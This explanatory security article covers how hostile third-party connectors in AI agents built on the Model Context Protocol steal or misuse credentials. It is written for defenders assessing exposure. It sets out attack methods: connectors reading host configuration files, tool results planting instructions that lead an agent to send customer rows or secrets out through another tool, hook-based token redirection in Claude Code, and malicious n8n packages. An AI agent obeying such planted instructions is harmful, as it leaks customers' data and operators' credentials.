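# Credential compromise through third-party connectors in AI agents with database access

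## Agents, connectors and the credentials they hold

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools that, for example, search a database or send an email. A connector is software that lets an agent use an outside service. Most services require proof that the caller is authorised, so a connection usually comes with a credential, which may be a password, an API key (a secret string that identifies a program to a service) or a token. An agent that does office work soon has several connections open, many of them through connectors written by outside companies or volunteers. Credential compromise through a third-party connector happens when someone who controls one connector steals or uses the credentials of the others.

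Conventional software has a version of this problem, since any outside library can turn out to be hostile. With agents, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the person who makes a request, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may also all be different parties. This separation favors confused deputy attacks, in which an attacker tricks a program into using legitimate rights that the attacker lacks.

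Many connectors now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Developers and their build systems download its main development kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July. The architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol (2026) divides the work between a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or Visual Studio Code. A server is the connector itself, even when it is a small program on someone's laptop. For each server, the host creates one client, a component that communicates only with that server.

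### One request, from question to answer

The example here is an invented online shop whose support team uses an agent. The agent's host runs on a machine in the office. The agent has had three connections for some time, and last week somebody added a fourth for printing shipping labels. The label vendor offers its connector either as a package to install or as a service on the vendor's own computers.

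| Connection | What lies behind it | Where the connector runs | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres database | 2,000,000 customer rows | Office machine | Database password |
| Data warehouse | Sales history for analysis | Office machine | API key |
| Customer-relations system | Complaints, emails, call notes | The system's maker | OAuth tokens |
| Shipping labels | Label printing and a carrier account | Office machine or the label vendor | API key (package) or OAuth tokens (service) |

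Before the user types a question, the host fetches a list of tools from every connector. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema. The host merges the lists into a single registry and gives it to the model, which relies on the descriptions to decide which tools to call. The connector's developer writes these descriptions. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) notes that many hosts do not show them to the user by default.

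An employee types that order 58213 arrived broken and the customer needs a replacement. The host sends this sentence and the tool list to the model. The model answers with a structured call that names the Postgres tool for looking up orders and gives the order number as its argument. The model doesn't need a password, and the call doesn't contain one. But a key can still reach the model if a user pastes it into the chat or a developer writes it into the agent's instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces copies of such keys to conversation history, logs, the agent's long-term memory, generated code and error messages.

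The host intercepts the model's call and passes it to the client for the Postgres connector. The host determines whether a person sees the call first. The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse a call. The client then sends the call to the connector, another program on the same machine, again without a credential.

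The connector uses the password only at the next step. It reads the password from its environment (the named values that an operating system gives a program at start-up), logs in to Postgres and sends the query. Postgres checks the password, then checks what the service account (the database account that the connector uses) may read. The connector does not send Postgres the identity of the employee who asked unless its author programmed it to.

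The connector returns the matching row as text to the client, which passes it to the host. The host adds it to the model's context, the text that the model works from. The model then calls the label tool with the name and address from that row as arguments. If the label connector runs on the vendor's computers, the client attaches an access token to the request, and the vendor's server checks the token. The label comes back as text in the same context as the customer's row.

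### On the user's machine or at a vendor

A local connector is a program that the host starts on its own machine. The two exchange messages over standard input and output, which the MCP documents call the stdio transport. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, such a connector should skip OAuth and take its credentials from the environment. This is convenient, but it puts secrets within reach of code that the shop did not write. Errico and colleagues report that in late 2025, Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar hosts ran local connectors without a sandbox by default, with the user's access to files, environment variables and the network. An employee who installs one to connect an agent to Slack may not realize that they are running a stranger's program under their own account.

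A remote connector runs on its operator's computers and usually serves many customers. It cannot read the office machine's files, but it receives the arguments of each call the agent sends and the token that comes with it. The tradeoff is that the shop cannot inspect the connector's code or tell when it changes. The connector may also hold its own credentials for other services it calls. The label vendor, for instance, might keep a token for the shop's carrier account, and a break-in at the vendor would then expose that token even though it never passed through the shop's agent.

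Authorisation is optional in MCP, and many operators leave it out. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found candidates through two search engines for internet-connected systems, then probed each one to confirm that it was an MCP server. Of the 7,973 live servers confirmed, 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers in the study's random sample were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer-relations server, from which anybody could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

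*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 audited internet-facing servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, compared with roughly 70% in the larger survey. The difference probably comes from how each team found its servers, and neither sample represents the connectors that a careful business would choose. Both figures also measure only protection against outsiders, and a label vendor that implements OAuth perfectly could still act against its own customers.

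### Passwords, keys and tokens

The shop's credentials pose different risks once they leak. A Postgres password belongs to a database account and has no limits of its own, so anyone who logs in with it can do everything the account is allowed to do. That access lasts as long as the password is valid, which in practice is often until someone remembers to change it. The database can still hinder a thief by refusing connections from unfamiliar addresses.

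An API key usually opens a service that anyone on the internet can reach. Some providers let customers restrict a key to certain actions, but many keys have no expiry date. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched 10 million web pages and found 1,748 exposed API credentials for 14 providers. Many had been public for months or years. Companies add to the risk when they share one key among all staff. According to Errico and colleagues, replacing a shared key means changing every employee's configuration, the logs record every action under the same identity, and one infected laptop exposes the key for the whole organisation.

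OAuth instead lets a user give a program some access to an account without handing over the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, illustrates this in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021) with a photo-printing service. The user logs in at a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service an access token made for this one delegation. An access token normally has an expiry time, a scope (the list of actions it permits) and, in MCP, an audience (the one service that should accept it). Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so even with an audience restriction, a thief can use a stolen token at the service it was issued for.

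Many authorisation servers issue a refresh token alongside the access token. The refresh token usually lasts longer, and its holder can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the user again, so it is often more useful to a thief than the access token.

### The OAuth authorisation-code flow

OAuth has been a published standard since 2012, and MCP builds on its successor, OAuth 2.1. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) is still a draft, last updated on 2 September. In OAuth, the "resource owner" is the user who owns the account, and the client is the program that requests access. The authorisation server logs the user in and issues tokens, and the resource server holds the data and accepts the tokens. These roles map fairly well onto MCP, where the MCP client acts as the OAuth client and the remote connector acts as the resource server.

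When the shop first linked its agent to the customer-relations system, the steps ran as follows.

1. The MCP client sent a request without a token. The connector refused it with error 401 and pointed to a document that names its authorisation server.
2. The client looked up that server's addresses and identified itself with a client ID. It also generated a one-time secret, the code verifier, and kept it.
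3. The client opened the employee's browser at the authorisation server. The web address carried a value derived from the code verifier, the scopes that the client wanted and the address of the connector for which it wanted the token.
4. The employee logged in there and approved the request. The password went to the authorisation server and nowhere else.
5. The authorisation server sent the browser back to the client's callback address with a short-lived authorisation code. The client checked that the answer came from the server it had chosen in step 2.
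6. The client sent the code and the code verifier directly to the authorisation server, bypassing the browser.
7. The authorisation server checked both and returned an access token and a refresh token.
8. From then on the client has attached the access token to every request. The connector must check each time that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this connector.

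The browser receives a code instead of the token. Someone who intercepts the code in step 5 cannot redeem it without the verifier, which has not left the client. Attackers therefore tend to target the handoffs between steps, for instance by getting a user to approve access for the wrong party.

A remote connector often has to go through the same flow a second time. It is a resource server to the agent and an OAuth client, with its own tokens, to the service behind it. Zhou and colleagues found this double role in 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that they could test fully. MCP forbids connectors to accept or pass along a token that was meant for another service. Without this rule, a token for the label connector might also give access to the customer-relations system.

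Some agent platforms store tokens outside the agent, in a token vault. *Back to the Future*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, examines these platforms and defines a connection as a combination of one tool, one agent and one user. The agent keeps only a connection ID, which is not a secret. At run time, the platforms follow one of two patterns. In the first, the agent presents the ID and a key that identifies the agent's developer, then receives the token and holds it for the length of the call. In the second, the vault attaches the token to the agent's request and forwards the request itself. A component that does this is a credential broker, and with it neither the agent nor its connector ever holds the token.

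### An attacker who controls a connector

An attacker can control a connector by publishing their own, taking over a legitimate one, or breaking into the company that operates it.

The easy way for an attacker to gain access is to publish a malicious connector. According to Errico and colleagues, the official MCP registry asked only for proof that the publisher owned a code repository or a web domain, with no code review or malware scan. When they wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, yet two packages with official-sounding names were available for download. A publisher can also add malicious code in a later update. In September 2025 an unofficial connector for the email service Postmark, with about 1,500 downloads a week, received an update that made it send the attacker a blind copy of every outgoing message. Users who always ran the latest version began leaking email without taking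 any action.

Attackers can take over legitimate connectors through ordinary weaknesses in software distribution. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes stolen maintainer accounts, poisoned dependencies and compromised build systems. A break-in at the connector's operator has much the same result for the shop, except that a remote connector can become malicious without the shop installing anything.

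An attacker who gains control of the label connector, by whatever route, can immediately write the tool descriptions and results that the model reads and see the arguments of every label request. The attacker also has whatever credentials the connector was given for its own work. If the connector is local, the attacker can run code on the office machine too. At this point, the attacker does not control the host, the model or the other three connectors.

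Other studies assume a different attacker. Zhou and colleagues assume the connector is honest and study outsiders who attack its login. Errico and colleagues also consider outsiders who can only plant text where an agent will read it, such as in a support ticket. A hostile connector can do everything those outsiders can, because its results also reach the model, and it doesn't depend on the agent opening a particular ticket.

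### Taking a credential, or using it where it lies

This attacker can do two kinds of harm to the shop's other connections, and a defence against one may do nothing about the other.

Suppose the shop installed the label connector as a package. When the package starts, it reads the configuration file where the host keeps the settings for all local connectors, finds the Postgres password and the warehouse key, and sends both to its author, who can then use the warehouse from anywhere without the agent. If the database refuses outside connections, the package can run the attacker's queries from the office machine instead. The stolen password works until the shop replaces it, even if the shop uninstalls the package. The Model Context Protocol (2026) security guidance also mentions the theft of tokens that a client has stored and tokens in a server's cache or logs.

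Now suppose that the shop chose the hosted version, which cannot read any file in the office. It returns the label for order 58213 and adds a claim that the carrier requires the contact details of all customers in the same postcode, in the notes field of the next request. If the model takes this for part of its task, it calls the Postgres tool. The Postgres connector logs in with its own password as usual, and the model sends the rows out of the shop as arguments of a label request. Changing the password would not help because no credential has leaked, and the database log shows the usual account connecting from the usual machine.

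One design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that servers should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the host enforces this. The label connector in the example complies with the principle because it never accesses the Postgres connector directly. However, the host gives text from all the connectors to one model, which reads from the Postgres connector instead. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, classes this as a cross-origin violation, in which a malicious server manipulates a trusted server's tools through the agent that connects them. A March blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project concludes that the risk depends on the mix of tools in a session and cannot be judged from any single server.

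An experiment by Kenney and colleagues shows the difference between stealing a credential and misusing it. In September 2026, they tested a vault sold by their employer, Corvic, that attaches credentials outside the agent's reach. Code in the sandbox made an authenticated call to GitHub and got a proper response, but their search of the environment, the request headers and the usual file locations found no token. This is a good result against theft, but anyone who can steer the code can still make authenticated calls to GitHub.

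The authors say that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out an authorised but destructive action. They scored each threat from 1 to 25, before and after adding the vault. The score for sending a credential to the wrong destination fell from 20 to 4. The score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, and the score for hostile instructions in material the agent reads fell from 25 to 12. A vendor's staff made these judgements about their own product, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. It is still believable that the vault helps less with the last two threats, because hiding a token does not reduce what the token permits.

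An attacker can also use the second harm to reach the first. Errico and colleagues built a remote connector with a harmless tool for looking up documentation and another for sending feedback. When an agent sends feedback, it gets back a thank-you message with a request for more information, supposedly required by company policy. The request covers the exact contents of any configuration files that contain secrets and the settings of all database connections. The message includes instructions to gather these with any tools the agent has and submit them through the feedback tool. The connector runs on someone else's computer and cannot open files on the user's machine, but it still receives the passwords if the agent complies.

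## Working out what one hostile connector could reach

The damage a hostile connector can do depends on what else the agent is connected to, so a review of that documentation connector's own permissions would not have revealed the danger. Anyone approving a new connector first needs a list of the agent's other connections.

### Listing the connections

The list has a row for every connection, including those unused for months. Each row gives the credential's type, scope, lifetime, storage location and owner.

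The scope column should show everything the service would permit, but people tend to write down only what they use the connection for. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes users of GitHub's MCP server giving its tools blanket permission, which could include reading and writing in both private and public repositories. According to Errico and colleagues, that server offers over 90 tools, including one that deletes files. Somebody who installed it only to read proposed code changes still has to list all of this.

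For a password or key with no expiry date, the lifetime is "until changed". For OAuth, the refresh token's lifetime matters most.

A secret is stored wherever a copy of it exists, and agents make copies during ordinary work. *MCPHunt* (2026) tested five models on 147 tasks with several connectors and no attacker. Agents copied credentials to places the original access controls did not cover while doing what the user had asked, such as moving a project to another directory.

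The owner is whoever can cancel the credential at the service that issued it. *MCP-DPT* splits an MCP deployment into six layers with different owners, so a row may need to list both someone at the shop who can cancel the key and a contact at the vendor who can stop the server.

The shop's list might look like this, with the label connector installed as a package. The scopes and lifetimes are assumptions.

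| Connection | Credential | Scope | Lifetime | Stored in | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres database | Service account password | Read every table, change orders | Until changed | Host's configuration file | Developer |
| Data warehouse | API key | Read all sales history | Until changed | Host's configuration file | Sales analyst |
| Customer-relations system | Access and refresh tokens | Read and edit complaints, emails and notes | 1 hour and 90 days | Host's token file | Head of support |
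| Shipping labels | API key | Print labels, charge the carrier account | Until changed | Host's configuration file | Employee who added it |

### Marking what each connector could read and influence

The reviewer then takes one connector at a time, assumes an attacker controls it, and works out which other credentials its code could read and which other tools it could influence through the agent.

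What the code can read depends on the machine and user account it runs under. For a local connector without a sandbox, the reviewer can log in as the employee who runs it and see what that account can open. A rented cloud machine also has a metadata service, a local address where programs can fetch the machine's cloud credentials. *Exposed by Design* names this service as a target for attackers who can make a connector send web requests for them. A remote connector normally can't read any of the other credentials unless its operator also runs another of the shop's connectors.

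To work out which tools the connector could influence, the reviewer should start by marking every tool in the same session. Maloyan and Namiot (2026) point out in *Breaking the Protocol* that the model's context does not track which server each piece of text came from. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious connector got an agent to reveal WhatsApp messages held by a separate, trusted connector. The malicious connector had a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. A model may refuse such instructions, but how often it does varies by model and setup, so the reviewer should remove a mark only if something outside the model would block the call.

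A connector's reach is the union of these two parts:

R = C ∪ T

C is everything that can be accessed with the credentials the connector can read, and T is everything that the tools it can influence can read or change. The customer table may be in both sets, in which case it counts once. The reviewer should still note both routes to it, because changing the password closes only the route through the credentials.

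| Hostile connector | Other credentials its code could read | Other tools it could influence | Reach beyond its own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping labels (package) | Postgres, warehouse, customer-relations | All | Everything those credentials permit |
| Shipping labels (hosted) | None | All | What the other tools can read or change |
| Postgres | Warehouse, customer-relations, labels | All | Everything those credentials permit |
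| Data warehouse | Postgres, customer-relations, labels | All | Everything those credentials permit |
| Customer-relations system | None | All | What the other tools can read or change |

If the shop's Postgres tool only looks up single orders, the hosted label connector can reach only single orders, while the label connector installed as a package can take the password and read every table. "None" is correct only as long as the agent has no tool that can read the configuration file.

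The shop may have much better reasons to trust the Postgres connector than the label package, but the connector can reach just as much. Reach measures the damage a takeover could do, without accounting for how likely it is.

### From reach to rows lost

For a single table, the number of rows an attacker can copy is

loss = min(number of rows, extraction rate × time)

If the label package steals the Postgres password and the service account can read everything, an attacker could copy all 2,000,000 customer rows in under seven minutes (400 seconds at an assumed 5,000 rows a second). At 500 bytes a row, that rate is 20 megabits a second, which many office connections can upload.

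If the shop noticed the theft and changed the password after one minute, it would have lost 300,000 rows. To keep the loss to 1% of the table, it would have to act within four seconds, which no person can do. Limiting how many rows the account can read, or how fast it can read them, would reduce the loss more here than responding faster.

The hosted connector has to get the rows through the agent. If each call returns 50 rows and takes ten seconds, the rate falls to 5 rows a second. The attacker gets 144,000 rows in an eight-hour day and needs more than four and a half days for the whole table. This limit no longer applies if a tool can export a table to a file and send the file, because the rows no longer pass through the model.

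The formula treats all rows as equally valuable, but a table with forty staff passwords may matter more than the entire customer table. It also covers only copying, while an account with permission to change orders could overwrite all of them with one command. When an attacker copies several tables over the same line, the tables share the extraction rate, so calculating each loss at full speed and adding them up would overstate the total.

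### When harmless permissions combine

Some permissions look harmless when listed separately but are dangerous in combination. Composio (2026), a company whose platform connects agents to other applications, reported such a case after a break-in that May. The attacker had obtained some employees' Gmail tokens. Some of the company's auxiliary systems let people sign in through an emailed link, as is common, so the attacker requested links, read them in the employees' mail, and signed in as those employees.

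A list of agent connections would have missed those systems, because a mailbox can give access to them even if no agent connects to them. The reviewer therefore has to repeat the marking for everything newly reached until there is nothing left to add. For a mailbox, this means adding each service that sends it sign-in links or password resets.

The shop's agent also has a dangerous combination of tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes leaks that need one tool to bring in outside text, another to read private data and a third to send data out. In the paper's example, a social media post contains instructions for the agent to read the host's configuration file and email it to the attacker. The shop's agent reads customers' emails in the customer-relations system, looks up private data in Postgres and sends text to the label vendor. A customer could try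 the same attack through a complaint, even if every connector is honest. Of the 12,230 tools that Zhao and colleagues analysed, 8.7% were usable in such a chain, and 27.2% of the 1,360 servers were exploitable. An agent can be exposed even if few of its tools are usable this way, because the attack needs only one for each role.

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often agent skills that are harmless alone become risky together. Skills are add-on bundles of instructions and scripts, and the team took theirs from a public registry called ClawHub. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed an individual check, which gave 211,575 possible pairs. A scanner looked for ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network, and flagged 22.25% of the pairs. After a person audited 200 of the flagged combinations, the team estimated that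 only 18.2% of all flagged combinations were real risks. With a further assumption, that is about 4% of all pairs.

At a rate of 4%, someone with ten skills, which form 45 pairs, could expect about two risky pairs if their choices resembled random draws from the registry. The team's tests also showed that whether an agent carried out a dangerous request depended mostly on the model, so a risky pair gives an attacker an opportunity but doesn't guarantee a loss.

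A high average blocking rate can hide a remaining path for data to leak. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) tested security rules that fifteen models each wrote for 114 real tools from four MCP servers. The rules blocked 89% of attacks, but nine of the fifteen sets still left at least one such path. One wrong rule is enough to leave a path open, so a reviewer can approve every connector individually and still end up with an unsafe agent.

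### How hostile connectors get installed

In January 2026, Maloyan and Namiot published a survey of 127 installation guides for MCP servers and identified four ways a malicious server could reach a user.

| Route | Share | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | 34% | The attacker registers a package under a near-identical name, such as "mcp-server-filesytem" |
| Supply-chain compromise | 28% | The attacker alters a package on which popular servers depend |
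| Social engineering | 23% | Tutorials and documentation send users to a malicious repository |
| Marketplace poisoning | 15% | The attacker gets a server into a marketplace for code-editor extensions, where vetting is limited |

The paper does not explain how its authors arrived at these percentages. They correspond to 43, 36, 29 and 19 guides, which add up to exactly 127, so the authors probably put each guide under a single route. The percentages are shares of guides, so they do not show that a third of hostile connectors arrive under misspelled names, and they give no basis for ranking the routes by danger.

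In 73% of the surveyed guides, the instructions include running npx, a command that downloads and starts a JavaScript package, directly from a GitHub address with no integrity check. Anyone who follows them runs whatever code is at that address at the time.

Real cases do not always fit the four routes. The Postmark connector, for instance, was the package its users had meant to install. The marketplace route has at least one serious precedent outside agents. In May 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026), an attacker used a tampered Visual Studio Code extension to get into a GitHub employee's device, then copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories. A local connector runs on an employee's machine in much the same way as an editor extension.

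A connector server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry. Servers with more GitHub stars were only slightly less likely to have a serious finding, after controlling for factors such as code size and age.

### Keys that open many connections

An integration platform such as Composio holds the credentials for many applications, and a developer can reach them all with one API key. In August 2026 the security company Cyera published a study of these platforms, *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Morag, 2026). Its researchers examined the systems of "hundreds of organizations" that were Cyera customers and searched publicly accessible files for leaked keys. Some of the keys belonged to startup founders and technology chiefs. A vice-president of engineering at one North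 American company had put a Composio key in a public code repository.

The study is vague about how many keys it found. Its introduction mentions thousands of exposed credentials, but it later describes hundreds of files with sensitive credentials and dozens of API keys for the platforms. It does not report how many keys still worked. Cyera sells tools for finding and controlling these integrations, and the article ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Its customers are not a random sample of companies, so the study cannot show how common such leaks are. It is well established that developers leak keys of this general type. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* covers a separate report that counted over 1.2 million exposed secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before.

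Cyera's laboratory test is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on the sample. The researchers created a Composio key with full access, though the default is none, and connected test accounts for Gmail, GitHub and the software-building service CircleCI. One read-only request with the key returned the Gmail access and refresh tokens, the GitHub token and the CircleCI key. They also used the Composio key to fetch the last ten emails. Morag describes the potential damage as "the union of every connected scope", which matches the definition of reach above. Replacing the Composio key would not have ended the incident, because the other tokens would still have worked.

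The result may no longer fully hold. Composio announced in May that it would now hide access tokens in the response to one of its requests for account details, and Morag doesn't say when the test was done. A customer can check by making the request with their own key.

If the shop moved its connections to such a platform, the list would need a row for the platform's key, with the scopes of all the connections behind it. A row with only the label "integration platform" would hide most of the shop's exposure.

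### What an inventory misses

Employees often connect agents to services without telling anyone. Cyera found 17 unsanctioned deployments of platforms that manage agents' access, among dozens of organisations that used them. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unauthorised MCP servers. These scans can find servers that listen on the network, but they miss local connectors that use standard input and output, which open no port, and hosted connectors, which run on somebody else's network. To find local connectors, the reviewer has to check the hosts' configuration files on employees' machines. The best place to look for hosted connectors is often the service they connect to, because many services, including Google and GitHub, show which outside applications a user has authorised.

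*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, advises organisations to periodically compare their registry of agents with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent or key missing from the registry. Denying access is a good way to find forgotten connections, because their users soon complain.

A vendor may rely on suppliers that its customers have never heard of. During the Composio break-in, the attacker obtained GitHub tokens that belonged to customers of Hyperagent (2026), an agent service that used Composio. A careful customer would have listed Hyperagent but missed Composio, which lost the token. Composio also found that 5,241 API keys had been in an auxiliary cache that the attacker could probably access, and no customer could have listed that cache. The shop can at least ask each vendor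 which other companies hold its tokens.

Composio warns that deleting a connection on its platform does not guarantee that the token stops working at the service that issued it. The connection's row should therefore stay on the list until that service has cancelled the credential.

Even a complete list goes out of date. Errico and colleagues report that almost all hosts enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the public registry and found that 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses. In 4.2% of cases, a server kept its name while its remote address moved to a different host. Many of these moves may be ordinary changes of hosting company, but the protocol does not alert existing users to them. The registry does not record tool definitions, so a reviewer cannot use it to check whether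 a tool has changed. The shop would have to save a copy of each connector's tool list and address when it approves the connector, and repeat the marking whenever either changes.

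## Keeping a connector away from stored credentials

The label connector, when installed as a package, can read the shop's other three credentials, although it needs none of them to print a label. The shop can block the paths to these credentials without having to judge whether the label vendor is honest.

### How a connector comes to read other secrets

The easiest way for a connector to get a stored credential is through environment variables. A program that starts another program usually passes on its own variables unless its developer prevents this. If an employee sets the warehouse key as a variable for the whole session, the host may pass it to every local connector. According to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, part of the manual for the company's coding agent, connectors bundled with a plugin can read the same variables as connectors a user sets up by hand.

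Some agents filter environment variables by name. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a default filter in OpenAI's coding agent that removes variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. Google's Gemini CLI has a longer list that includes PASSWORD and AUTH, according to Mintlify's *Environment Variables*. Neither list of names would catch DB_URL, which appears in an example in Anthropic's manual and is a common name for a database address that contains the password.

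A connector can also get credentials from the host's configuration file, which often holds the keys of several connectors. Making the file readable only by its owner protects it from other people's accounts on the machine, but not from a local connector, which normally runs under the owner's account. Passwords also appear in the commands that start connectors, as in a Postgres example in Anthropic's manual that includes the database password. On Linux, any program can normally list the commands of all running programs.

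Some platforms load connectors into their own process. Encrypting stored credentials doesn't protect them from such a connector, since the platform has to decrypt them before use. Visual Studio Code has a similar weakness. It encrypts its extensions' secrets, but Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) points out that extensions run without a sandbox, so a malicious one can fetch the encryption key and read the others' secrets.

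Developers can easily forget that logs may contain credentials. A bearer token travels in the authorisation header of each request, so a connector that logs whole requests for debugging also logs the token. Adobe's *Protecting secrets* advises developers to keep these headers and raw tokens out of debug logs. If the shop later connects its agent to a log-search tool, the model can read any token in those logs.

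An attacker can also load code into a connector that already has a secret. OSV's *CVE-2026-44995* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes this problem in the agent OpenClaw. A malicious workspace configuration could set start-up variables that made a connector's process run the attacker's code. Version 2026.4.20 fixed the flaw.

### The n8n packages

The automation platform n8n links applications such as advertising accounts and payment services. Users can add connectors called community nodes, which anyone can publish on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. *n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026), a January report for the security company Endor Labs, described npm packages that posed as n8n integrations to steal credentials.

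The Hacker News listed eight packages with about 28,000 downloads in total, and Endor Labs later confirmed a ninth. Neither report gives the number of victims, but it was probably much lower than the download count because automated scanners and mirrors also download packages.

The package that Raj and Plate analysed posed as a connector for Google Ads, and it worked as follows.

1. A user installed the package, and it appeared in n8n's editor next to the official connectors.
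2. Its form asked for the user's Google Ads credentials, including a refresh token, and for a "License Key".
3. n8n encrypted these values and saved them in its database.
4. When the user ran a workflow, the package requested its credentials through n8n's standard function. n8n decrypted them and returned them as plain text.
5. The package sent them to the attacker's server, under the pretence of checking a licence.

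The package took what the user had entered in the package's own form. Raj and Plate call a compromised node a gateway to everything the victim has connected, but the code they describe does not take any other connector's credentials.

Community nodes run without a sandbox and with the same rights as n8n itself, so they can read its environment variables and files. Code with that access could probably also have decrypted the credentials of every other connection on the platform.

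A sandbox would have protected those other connections but not the Google Ads token, which the user deliberately gave to the package. A rule that let the package contact only Google's addresses would have stopped this theft, since the attacker's server was on an unrelated hosting service. A reviewer could also have been suspicious of a package with a name made of random letters, no clear description and 32 versions published in a short time. Companies that run n8n on their own machines can switch off community nodes, as n8n advises.

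### Redirecting a connector's traffic

A malicious package can also obtain a token without reading it from the host's storage. Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) demonstrates this with a package that makes Claude Code send its connector traffic through the attacker's proxy, a program that relays traffic between two systems.

Claude Code keeps the addresses of its connectors in .claude.json, a file in the user's home folder. The file also records which project folders the user has agreed to trust. Any program running under the user's account can edit it.

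In Mitiga's demonstration, the package runs a script during installation that marks developers' usual code folders as trusted. The user then downloads a repository into one of these folders. The repository contains a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at the start of a session, and Claude Code doesn't ask about it because the folder is already trusted. The hook replaces the Atlassian connector's address with the proxy's address. The next time Claude Code signs in to Atlassian or refreshes its token, the token passes through the proxy.

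The hook runs at every start, so it reverses any correction the user makes to the address, and the attacker receives any replacement token. Anyone cleaning up has to remove the package and the hook first, then restore the address, and replace the token last.

The attack requires someone to install the malicious package under an account that uses Claude Code with an OAuth connector, and the hook has to arrive in a folder that the package has marked. Mitiga does not report any real victims. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude Code stores sign-ins separately for each address, so a changed address could trigger an unexpected request to sign in again, which may warn the user.

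Mitiga also reports that Claude Code stores the tokens themselves in .claude.json. This conflicts with Anthropic's *Authentication*, which gives other locations for credentials. The redirection works wherever the tokens are stored, because the attacker only needs to change the address.

Mitiga reported the problem on 10 April 2026, and Anthropic ruled it out of scope two days later. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking*, the reason was essentially that the user had already consented to what might happen next. The ruling is defensible, as Mitiga itself says, because an attacker who can run code under someone's account can do a great deal of harm even if that one file is protected.

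Mitiga counters that an ordinary malicious package takes whatever it finds during installation and stops, while this one keeps collecting tokens after the victim has replaced them. The trust setting is also hard to defend, because the trust prompt offers little protection if any package can fill in the answer. Claude Code shows that prompt because a repository can be hostile. Check Point Research's *RCE and API Token Exfiltration Through Claude Code Project Files* describes how hooks in a repository could run commands on a developer's machine without any malicious package. As long as Anthropic considers this out of scope, the shop should watch the file for changes itself.

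### Plaintext storage since 2025

In April 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported that MCP software often stored long-lived keys as plain text. Its *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* lists official connectors for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps among those affected. On macOS, every account on the computer could read Claude Desktop's configuration file and the conversation logs of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. A volunteer-made connector for the design tool Figma saved its token in a file that other accounts could read and, with some settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could swap in a token for their own Figma account, and the victim would then save confidential designs there.

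Two months later, researchers at the identity company Okta found the same file permissions in the default configurations of Claude Desktop, Cursor and Visual Studio Code (Winterford, Vakil and colleagues, 2025, *Threat Research*). In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers and found that the developers of 48% of them recommended putting secrets in a .env file, a plain-text list of environment variables.

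By May 2026, AI tools still varied in how well they protected stored credentials. Netwrix examined 14 tools and found that GitHub Copilot's command-line tool used the operating system's encrypted password store, but saved credentials in plain text on Linux machines without one. Claude Code used Keychain, Apple's password store, on macOS and a file that only its owner could read on Linux. Continue.dev still kept its keys in plain text by default. Claude Desktop's configuration file was also still in plain text, and other accounts could often read it on macOS. The coding tool Cline kept its connector settings in a file that Visual Studio Code copied to GitHub's cloud if the user had turned on settings sync.

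More connectors now use OAuth, so users have fewer long-lived keys to paste into files, but the host still has to store the resulting tokens. *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext*, published by SecretSpec, which makes a tool for managing secrets, reports that Claude Code 2.1.257 on Linux kept its connectors' access tokens in a plain-text file. Other accounts could not read the file, but a hostile connector running as the same user could. OpenAI's Codex lets users choose to store these tokens in the system key store instead.

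### The dispute over Claude Code's Keychain item

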